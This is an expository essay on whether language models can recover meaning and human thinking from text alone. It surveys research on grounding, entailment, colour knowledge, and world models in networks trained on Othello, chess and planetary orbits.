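Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word doesn't get its meaning mainly from the object it refers to. "Justice" has no obvious object. Anyone can imagine an aphid-sized accordion, though nobody has seen one. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people once used the two names without knowing this, so the names can't have meant the same to them.

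Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or intelligent ants that use a smell instead of paper. We recognize these as stamps, even if we had never considered them before, because somebody pays for them and they get a letter delivered. The concept consists largely of its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this account of meaning conceptual role theory. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

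If this theory is right, text is a promising source of meaning, because people's concepts influenced what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare a learner of text to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite Packard and colleagues (1980), who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct, from measurements of only one dimension, the shape of a system that varies in several. Whether this works for text and thought is an empirical question, but the result is a good reason not to settle it by intuition.

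Still, a network of relations may not determine what it is about. Suppose someone exchanged the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The new texts would be as consistent as the old ones. Hearts would be on the right, British drivers would keep to the right, and a reader who had never had a body could not tell that anything was wrong. Text can therefore contain every relation between left and right without showing which is which, though someone would only have to point once to supply the missing information.

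Something like this seems to hold for actual models. Piantadosi and Hill cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that a model trained on text had recovered key features of how colours are arranged, and Patel and Pavlick (2021), who found that models could align the rest of their structure with a domain after only a few examples connecting words to it. Bender and Koller's octopus would be in a similar position. He has no experience of a coconut's look and weight, which are part of its conceptual role, but he may know a good deal of the rest.

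Bender and Koller noted that researchers had begun to train translation models on separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. They conceded that if such models became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also offered the answer that accurate translation does not require meaning. That answer is consistent, but it makes a model's lack of "meaning" less interesting.

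### Thought without senses, and reference at second hand

Another version of the objection concerns thought instead of meaning. On this version, language models do not genuinely think, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers denies that genuine thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. It might think about arithmetic, judge that one plus one is two, and then prove that there are infinitely many primes.

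Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. One reason he considers is that all concepts might consist partly of sensory material, but the evidence from psychology supports this for concepts like red and not for concepts like two. Another is that all thought might depend on the body or on connections to the environment, but the usual arguments show only that some thought does. Many philosophers distrust inferences from what we can conceive to what is possible. Still, anyone who objects that thought *requires* senses ought to explain why the arithmetician is impossible. Chalmers claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't settle whether they think.

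Chalmers also says that a being with language but no other contact with the world could learn who Barack Obama is by reading about him, as most people have, but could not fully grasp red. He compares this being to Mary, an imaginary scientist who learns all about colour in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably and knows how red relates to orange and to wavelengths of light, but her understanding is incomplete until she sees the colour.

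A word may refer to something its user has never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the mathematician Peano, whom we can talk about because other people in our community used his name before us. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words of models trained on that community's writing may refer to things in much the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion after distinguishing five meanings of "grounding". A representation may connect to things in the world, to sensory representations, to other words, to a partner's understanding in a conversation, or to facts in a database. They think only the first matters for whether a model's internal states are about anything. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a pitch isn't enough, because we would still have to explain what makes the image about pitches. A connection to the world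 depends on the right causal history, which they think some models have, particularly those that developers trained further on people's judgements of their answers. This training might help because people mark down false answers, so the facts have some influence on which internal states the training keeps.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this achieves, given that Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether the models understand anything. The question is fair, because reference is rather easy to achieve. Someone who has picked up the word "quark" from a magazine refers to quarks and may know nothing else about them. It is more useful to ask how much of people's knowledge about things a learner can extract from their sentences, and there are some theorems about this.

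### Learning from statements that two things are equal

Bender and Koller mentioned that the tests programmers write contain some information about how code behaves. Lines such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" check that two expressions have the same value. Since programmers mostly write tests that they expect the program to pass, somebody who reads enough of these lines could begin to work out what the expressions do. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) investigated how much can be learned this way in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

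The learner in this setup has much more help than it would have in practice. It can pick any two expressions and any context and ask an oracle whether the expressions have the same value there, and the oracle always answers correctly. After a finite number of questions, the learner must assign a representation to each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then uses two of these representations to decide whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has recovered the expressions' meanings, at least well enough to determine equality.

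The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property called strong transparency. Plain arithmetic has this property, since 2 + 6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the expression's representation. Both 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 lead to the string "8", so they get the same number.

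The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its surroundings. Take this small program in the language Python:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

M is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know, and it may be infinite. Other programs in the language have another number in place of the 5. The learner has to find out whether leq() always has the same value as True. Suppose it asks about the programs with 1, 10 and 1,000, and the oracle answers each time that the two are equal. M could be infinite, in which case they are equal in every program, but it could also be 1,001, in which case they differ from 1,001 onwards. However many questions the learner asks, an M just above the largest number it has tried would produce the same answers as an infinite M. So no learner can succeed for every possible M.

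The proof is sound, but it shows less about text than it seems to. Someone who could run the programs would also see only finitely many results and would know no more about M. Only an agent that already knew M would do better, so the theorem is as much about the limits of induction as about missing contact with the world. The theorem also requires perfect learning. The researchers note that a learner that only has to handle numbers up to some maximum can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million.

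Real text is less reliable and less complete than the oracle, because writers make mistakes and nobody has written down the answer to every question a learner might ask. But text also contains more than statements of equality. For example, a programmer might explain in a comment what M is. Natural language is not strongly transparent, since what "she" and "the dog" refer to depends on the context. Merrill and his colleagues expect this to make natural language harder to learn than code, but they make no strong claim that their proof applies to natural language.

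### Learning from what speakers bother to say

A more optimistic theorem concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, a learner could work out entailments from the probabilities of sentences.

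They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks sentences at random from all those she believes. Once she has said that John has two cats, she is exactly as likely to add that he has a cat as to repeat herself, since both sentences are certain to be on her list. Once she has said only that he has a cat, she is less likely to add that he has two, because sometimes she believes that he has just one. In general, if p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by y, then x entails y exactly when

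p(x, y) = p(x, x)

Nobody talks like this, so they turn to speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers try to tell the listener something new and to be brief. The probability of their next sentence rises with the information it adds and falls with the effort of saying it. For these speakers x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

where "stop" means that the text ends there. The right-hand side compares saying y twice with saying it once. The second y tells the listener nothing, so the ratio reflects only the effort it costs. If x entails y, then y is just as uninformative after x, and the two ratios agree.

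This is a direct reply to Bender and Koller's third premise. People avoid saying what they have already implied, so the form of a text carries some information about its meaning. But the theorem assumes a perfect model of the text, and the second ratio depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. They hardly ever do, so training gives a real network little reason to estimate that frequency well. The researchers estimate that simple counting would require about ten billion sentences to handle sentences of four words, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Sentences of ten words would require about ten million times as many.

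They tested the idea on an artificial language with seven possible utterances and three possible states of the world. A very simple statistical model could then tell entailed pairs from others better than chance. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea on actual English in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*. They computed the score for models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, Meta's model of 2023, on several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. On the broad collections, the score picked out entailment well above chance, and did so more accurately with better models, but the relationship ran opposite to the theory's prediction. The theory implies that people avoid entailed sentences, yet the models found them *more* likely than others.

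The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves. The researchers looked for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. These made up about 0.2 per cent of sentences in Wikipedia and almost 2 per cent in a collection of news articles, whereas the ideal speaker would produce a few in 100,000 at most. People sometimes repeat themselves to explain their reasoning, as in "all the shops were closed, so the bakery was closed too". The second clause adds nothing by strict logic, but it helps the reader follow the writer's point.

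So the models had learned something about entailment from text, which counts against the view that form contains no trace of meaning. But part of the theorem's appeal was that its rule was supposed to identify entailments without outside help, and the researchers needed human labels to discover that the rule had to be reversed. Even then, the reversed rule did not always hold, since the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". The failure is rather encouraging for anyone interested in human thinking, because writers include a step of their reasoning in redundant sentences like the one about the bakery.

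### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a good test of what text carries about the world, because sighted people learn it by looking and a text-only model cannot see. People blind from birth are in a comparable position, although they have bodies, other senses and sighted friends.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about everything except colour.

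If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have known colour best, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. It is easy to say that elephants are grey, but harder to describe their shape. The researchers concluded that blind people infer how animals look from what kind of animal they are and where they live. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can work out that they probably have fur. Colour is hard to infer in this way, because even closely related animals, such as polar bears and grizzlies, can differ in colour.

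Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that language can teach people about appearance without explicit descriptions. Words for similar animals occur in similar contexts, and the similarities a simple statistical model finds in text partly match people's judgements of how the animals look. Kim and her colleagues answered that people also need inference to get from such patterns to appearance. Both sides think language contains information about appearance beyond explicit descriptions, and they disagree mostly about how people learn it.

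### Models that rate colours and sounds

Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar two colours, musical pitches, loudnesses, tastes, consonants or instrument sounds were. The models' ratings correlated in all six domains with those of people who had seen, heard or tasted the real thing. The researchers could also reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' answers, with violet next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. GPT-4, which was trained on pictures as well as text, was not consistently better than the other models at comparing colours.

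The result shows that text contains a good deal of information about how sensations relate to one another. It is less clear how much of this the models had learned from people's remarks about colour. They received colours as the codes that web designers use, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could therefore judge how similar two colours are partly by comparing numbers, which people don't do when they see colours.

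Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in Nature Human Behaviour, compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by large groups of people. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant the thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through sight, smell or touch, or which part of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings were most like people's on the non-sensory scales, less like them on the sensory scales, and least like them on the movement scales. Models that had also learned from pictures came closer to people on the scales related to sight.

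This is roughly what we would expect if text records people's opinions of things more fully than how they handle them. In the symposium of Lupyan and colleagues, Anna Ivanova likewise reports that models do worse on physical and spatial knowledge than on social concepts. All these findings come from models of 2025 or earlier. Repeating them with the newest models would not be straightforward, because most leading models now train on pictures too, so their results would no longer show what text alone contributes.

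Chalmers cites evidence that pictures add surprisingly little on other tests. OpenAI gave law exams and similar tests to two versions of GPT-4, one that used only text and one that also used images, and their scores were mostly very close. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, because lawyers have written at length about what law exams cover, while few people have ever described which muscles they use to peel an orange.

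### The obvious and the hard to say

Some facts are missing from text because everybody knows them. People rarely mention that a dog has four legs, and are more likely to mention it when a dog has three. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it makes word counts a poor measure of how often things happen.

A shopper who sees a yellow banana calls it a banana, but if it is green she may well mention the colour. A reader who counted colour words in text might therefore conclude that bananas are usually green. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with the colours mentioned in text and those predicted by language models. The models' predictions were closer to the misleading counts in text than to people's answers. Models that had also trained on images did better.

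These were small models by current standards. A larger model can correct some of the bias by using other sentences, such as a line in a children's book saying that bananas are yellow, or a painter's advice on mixing the right shade for a banana. Reporting bias makes obvious facts rare in text but seldom removes them completely. A fact so obvious that nobody has had a reason to write it down would be a more serious gap.

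Other things are missing from text because they are hard to put into words. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Sean Trott gives the example of faces. We see them every day, but he has never read a description of one that really fits, unless it said the person looks just like someone he already knows. How much a language can express also depends on its speakers. English speakers agree far more on words for what they see than on words for what they smell, while the Jahai, a group of hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as sights. A model trained on Jahai conversation might therefore learn more about smell than one trained on the same amount of English.

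### Pictures and captions

If text and pictures both carry information about the same world, networks trained on either might come to organize it in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) claim that they do, and more so as the networks improve. To test this, they took captioned pictures and found, for each picture, the other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar, and for each caption, the other captions that a language model represents as most similar. They then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

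Despite this trend, agreement was still low. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a lot or a little. The score also depends on the size of the collection. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a beagle on a sofa are likely to be the few other dogs, and almost any sensible system will find them. Among millions, they will be other beagles on sofas, and a model given only the captions may miss them because the captions may not mention the sofa. A good score on a small collection shows that two models share broad categories, but not that they share a representation of reality.

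The evidence is stronger for narrow domains. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that text-only models arrange colours and spatial directions almost exactly as models also trained on pictures do. For colour at least, text seems to preserve much of the structure but leave out what red looks like and some plain facts, such as those about the colour of bananas.

### Several ways to know that a flamingo is pink

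All of this concerns what people know, but it shows little about how they use that knowledge. Trott explains why tests in words can't easily show more. A researcher can only test a text-only model by giving it words and reading its reply. If a task can be written down, some solution to it might also be learnable from text, even if people solve it another way. For example, Trott had assumed that people use their experience of rocks and vases to decide that "it" means the vase in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Some models trained only on text respond much as people do, even though they have no physical experience of objects.

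One theory holds that people understand such sentences by simulating the scene, using some of the brain areas they also use to see and act. If so, a text-only model would be following a different procedure. But Trott notes that while there is good evidence that people run such simulations, it is much less clear that understanding depends on them.

Asked what colour a flamingo is, a sighted person may picture one from memory, while a person born blind may remember being told. A language model may rely on how often "pink" occurs near "flamingo", or on something more complex about birds that eat shrimps. All three answer "pink" correctly, but their different methods should show in harder cases. Someone who pictures two objects to decide which is darker should take longer when their shades are close, and someone who relies on what people say should make mistakes when people mostly mention exceptions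 to the usual colour.

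## Othello, chess and planetary orbits: learning from records of moves

The record of a chess game lists the moves but not the reasons for them. A player may have spent four minutes on her eighteenth move, tempted by a sacrifice and then worried about her own king, but the record shows only that she moved a rook to e1. Much of this thinking is probably wordless, since strong players often see that a move looks wrong before they can say why. Game records are therefore a good way to test whether a network can recover thinking from its products alone.

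Researchers know the rules of Othello and chess exactly, so they can work out the true position after every move and compare it with what a network represents. Chess websites have logged billions of games, enough to train a network on games alone. Such a network might infer the position on the board, which moves the players think are good, or how they judge this.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several discs, so a reader who has only the list of moves must work through the game to tell which discs are black.

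Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. They treated each game as a sentence and each square as a word. There were 60 words, because the four central squares hold discs at the start. Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that C4 lies next to C5, or that discs have colours. They trained the network only to predict the next move.

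Researchers trained one network on 20 million Othello games, which a computer had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not simply memorized games, they trained a new network without the games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games. The new network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

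They then looked inside the network with probes, small classifiers that test whether some fact can be read off a network's internal activity. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, was wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the squares on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on the network's training.

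Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal board. They took an unfinished game and, without changing the list of moves, adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's readout showed that one disc had changed colour. If the network used its internal board, it should now predict the moves legal on the altered board, and it did. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

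*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. When the researchers looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, a linear probe classified about 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly. They could also edit the network's representation of the board more easily, changing a disc's owner by adding one fixed set of numbers at each layer. When a probe fails to find a human concept in a model, it may only be because the researchers used the wrong description.

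Later work supports the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

But the random games contained no player's thinking to recover, because a random number generator chose the moves. The experiment shows that a network can reconstruct a hidden situation from a record of actions, which is an important part of the argument from prediction, but it does not show that a network can reconstruct the thinking behind those actions.

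Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from human championships. It made illegal predictions 5 per cent of the time, and the best probe got about 9 per cent of squares wrong. They then measured which squares influenced each network's predictions. The network trained on random games relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network also relied on many others, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. This is suggestive, but there were too few games to take it much further.

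### One rule or a great many

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the Othello network updates its internal board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so the network may be able to predict moves from a few simple features. Edits to the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

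*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger criticism, citing a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong which found that the network's calculations amount to a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic here is a local rule, such as "if the last move was A4, B4 was yours and C4 is mine, then B4 is now mine". Thousands of such rules could cover nearly every position that comes up. A person who knows Othello has a more general method, which is to look along each line from the new disc to the next disc of the same colour.

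*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) holds that the network has an internal world model and also relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics". That seems the most reasonable reading. A network that pieces the board together from many local rules still represents the board, and the edits show that it uses this representation. But the network may update it quite differently from how a person would, and the difference would show mainly in unusual positions.

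### Chess, and how good the players were

The results from random games left it unclear whether real games would work as well. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on the network trained on championship games. Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games, so he switched to chess and downloaded 16 million games from Lichess, a website where people play one another. He trained two small networks to predict the written record of each game's moves, one character at a time.

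The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating games from memory. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of the squares, against 75 per cent in an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted from the internal board a piece the network was about to move. This edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent. The share was lower without the edit because the network kept moving the missing piece.

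Unlike a random number generator, people on Lichess try to win, and they differ in skill. Chess players measure their strength in Elo points, which run from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for the best professionals. Karvonen's game records did not include these ratings, but a probe of the network's activity could tell players below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90 per cent accuracy, against 69 per cent for an untrained network. Skill is a hidden cause of a player's moves, and knowing it helps to predict the next one, so by Sutskever's argument a predictor should come to represent it.

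To test whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen took its average activity in games by strong players and subtracted its average activity in games by weak ones. He then added the difference to the network's activity while it played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, the leading chess program. From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised the network's win rate only from 70 to 72 per cent, but subtracting it lowered the win rate to 12 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the win rate from 17 to 43 per cent.

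This probably happened because a game full of random moves looks like a game between bad players, so the network predicted more bad moves. It could have played better, but its training had rewarded accurate prediction, not winning. A test of such a model's chess can therefore underestimate what it has learned if the game so far suggests a weak player.

Later systems take the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes one of them, Maia-2, a single network that predicts moves for 11 levels of skill, including the mistakes typical of each. A user can keep the position fixed, change the rating, and see how the predicted move changes. The network has learned something much closer to judgement than to the rules, though it is the average judgement of a large group of players.

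### Better than every player in the record

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to imitate the people in game transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than all of them. They also proved that making the network favour its most probable moves can produce this result.

A program normally picks a move at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, but it can first raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. T is called the temperature, and a low temperature makes probable moves even more probable.

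Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, while the others are spread evenly over twelve mistakes, with 5 per cent making each one. A program that imitates the players faithfully plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of one half, the program squares the probabilities. The best move then has 0.16 and the twelve mistakes have 0.03 between them, so after rescaling the program plays the best move about 84 per cent of the time. This works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the errors are split among many different moves.

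This works only if the players make different errors. If the other 60 per cent all fall into the same trap, then by the same calculation the program falls into it 69 per cent of the time, more often than the players do. The record of many mediocre games can therefore contain better chess than any one of the players plays, but it can also preserve a widespread misconception.

So a network can outplay the people in its data without new ideas or deeper thought. Its strength is therefore poor evidence that it has recovered anybody's thinking. The move it plays in each position may come from a different group of players, and possibly nobody ever reasoned the way the resulting games suggest.

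### Grandmaster chess without a search

Strong chess players look ahead by imagining a move, the reply, and their answer to it. Chess programs search ahead in the same way, but on a much larger scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play if it chose its moves without this search.

Researchers took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a network to predict these estimates from the position alone. The network plays by scoring each legal move once and picking the best.

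The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in blitz, a form of chess in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, while DeepMind's program AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with the help of search. Memory can't explain the network's score, because the training data contained fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions.

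So two systems can compute nearly the same function by different procedures. Stockfish examined a large number of continuations to produce each evaluation, and the network learned to estimate the result without being given any of them. People contributed only the positions, and the network learned Stockfish's judgement of them, so the network's strength is not evidence of how much human thinking a record contains.

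The network's mistakes also reflected this difference in procedure. Stockfish's estimates had put every forced win at 100 per cent, so the network could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. With no memory of its previous move, it might start on one plan, switch to another, and eventually fail to win. A person who has seen how to force checkmate normally carries it out. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning, so the network did not play entirely without help. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, much lower than its rating against people. The researchers suggest that this is because people resign lost games that a program would play on, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely.

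A network without a programmed search may still do something like looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, with its search switched off. In many tactically complicated positions, the network's choice depended partly on representations of later moves. The experiments examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compared several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to more than one line and to moves up to seven ahead, but reported that the behaviour depended heavily on the position.

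*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network can look ahead and still not act on what it finds, because learned priors (general expectations about which moves tend to be good) can override the look-ahead. Many human players have likewise calculated that a sacrifice works and then played something safer.

Leela learned chess by playing against itself, so its ability to look ahead does not show that it recovered a human method. Looking ahead helps any chess player, and a network can develop some form of it without human games. If a network trained on human games also looked ahead, that similarity to human players would be weak evidence that the games had taught it how people think.

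A more specific resemblance would be better evidence. Maia-3, a successor of Maia-2 that also imitates human players, comes closer to providing one. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that later layers of the network become more important to Maia-3's choice of move when it imitates higher-rated players. The paper compares this with a finding that people plan further ahead as they become more expert. The parallel is loose, because the later layers might follow a line of play further or might make finer judgements about the current position.

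### When players stop to think

Chess websites also log how long each player takes over a move, so their records contain a faint trace of the players' thinking. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used these times to build a system called Allie.

Allie learned from 91 million blitz games on Lichess. It takes in the moves so far, both players' ratings and the time limit, and makes three predictions: the next move, the number of seconds a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. For each move the training procedure adds up three penalties,

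−log p(move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

and works to make the total small. A player can also resign, which the network treats as one more possible move.

Allie correctly predicted people's exact moves 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia networks. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, reached 53.7 per cent, presumably because its training text included many chess games. No model could get close to 100 per cent, because different people play different moves in the same position. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated strongly with people's actual times and were longer at critical moments.

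The researchers then used the predicted times to control a search. Allie repeatedly plays out possible continuations, concentrating on promising moves and using the network's own predictions to judge where they lead. The number of continuations is proportional to the predicted thinking time, so Allie searches most where a person would think longest. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people with ratings from 1,000 to 2,600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of only 49 points. Imitation without a search and imitation with a search of constant length both matched the players' strength much less closely.

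This is some of the best evidence that a record of actions contains information about the process behind them. Allie learned where the hard decisions are from human games alone, without a strong chess program to identify them. But it learned when people think, not what they think. A player may spend twenty seconds calculating a sacrifice, trying to remember an opening, or recovering from the loss of a bishop. The researchers supplied the search procedure, modelled on AlphaZero's, so Allie combines human timing with a machine's way of searching.

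At predicting moves it has since been overtaken. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves at present.

### Planets that obey a law the network has not learned

Planets don't think, but their paths raise the same question in a form that is easier to check. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

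F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, about which ellipses are no help. A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's law, or neither.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network on lists of the planets' positions. Its predictions of new orbits accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then tested what it had learned by giving it a new task with very few examples. Many rules fit a few examples, so the way a learner fills in the rest shows which rules it tends to prefer. This tendency is called inductive bias. A physicist who knows Newton's law, for example, needs only a few measured forces to work out the others.

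For the new task, the researchers trained the network further on the forces acting on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Each planet's distance and direction from the sun were enough to predict the remaining forces, but the network's predictions were poor.

They then repeated the test with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. For one sample of systems the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. For other samples it returned different but equally meaningless formulas. A simple comparison program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities made good predictions, and the formula that best fitted them was Newton's law every time.

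The comparison may have been unfair, because the other program was given the planet's mass and the network could not have worked it out from the path. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. The network also failed the test on our own solar system, where the problem does not arise because the scaling removes the masses.

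They also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and the force values for ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were also poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text. The experiment was small and newer models may do better, but it shows that a model may fail to apply a law to unlabelled numbers even when the law is in the record and in the model's answers to exam questions.

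The same kind of test casts some doubt on the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, but the networks did not always do this. They were also especially likely to give two different positions the same label if the same moves were legal in both. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, some reconstructions had wrong discs but exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

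These networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move, but that was still a good deal. When a network that had already learned to predict Othello moves was trained further to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the network

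Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without that information, it is hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

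Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added a little noise in training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, it learned something like Kepler's method. A linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only the last two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly, and the dimensions less well.

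Some algebra shows why two positions make such a difference. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

The network already has the first two terms, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which depends directly on the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue the curve. This method also predicted more accurately because it is less sensitive to noise, so ordinary training for accuracy would lead the network to fit ellipses rather than use Newtonian forces.

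Liu and colleagues' correction has limits. Their sun always had the same mass, while the suns in Vafa and colleagues' study varied, and nobody can work out an unknown sun's mass from two positions of a planet. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which show that the force is present in the network but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues' edits gave stronger evidence of use. A probe can also find only what researchers already know to look for, which seriously limits its value for discovering a player's unknown way of thinking.

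### What the moves leave open

The position in a game is relatively easy to recover because the moves and the rules determine it completely, and nearly every prediction depends on it. A player's judgement is harder to recover because each move is only one sample of it, and people who judge a position differently often choose the same move. A large number of games narrows the possibilities. *Matilda* cites a system that can identify a player from her games with high accuracy, so the record does contain personal style. Imitating a player's style takes more data than identifying the player. Training Maia further on one person's games improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points when there were at least 5,000 games, but with about 1,000 games the original network was often better.

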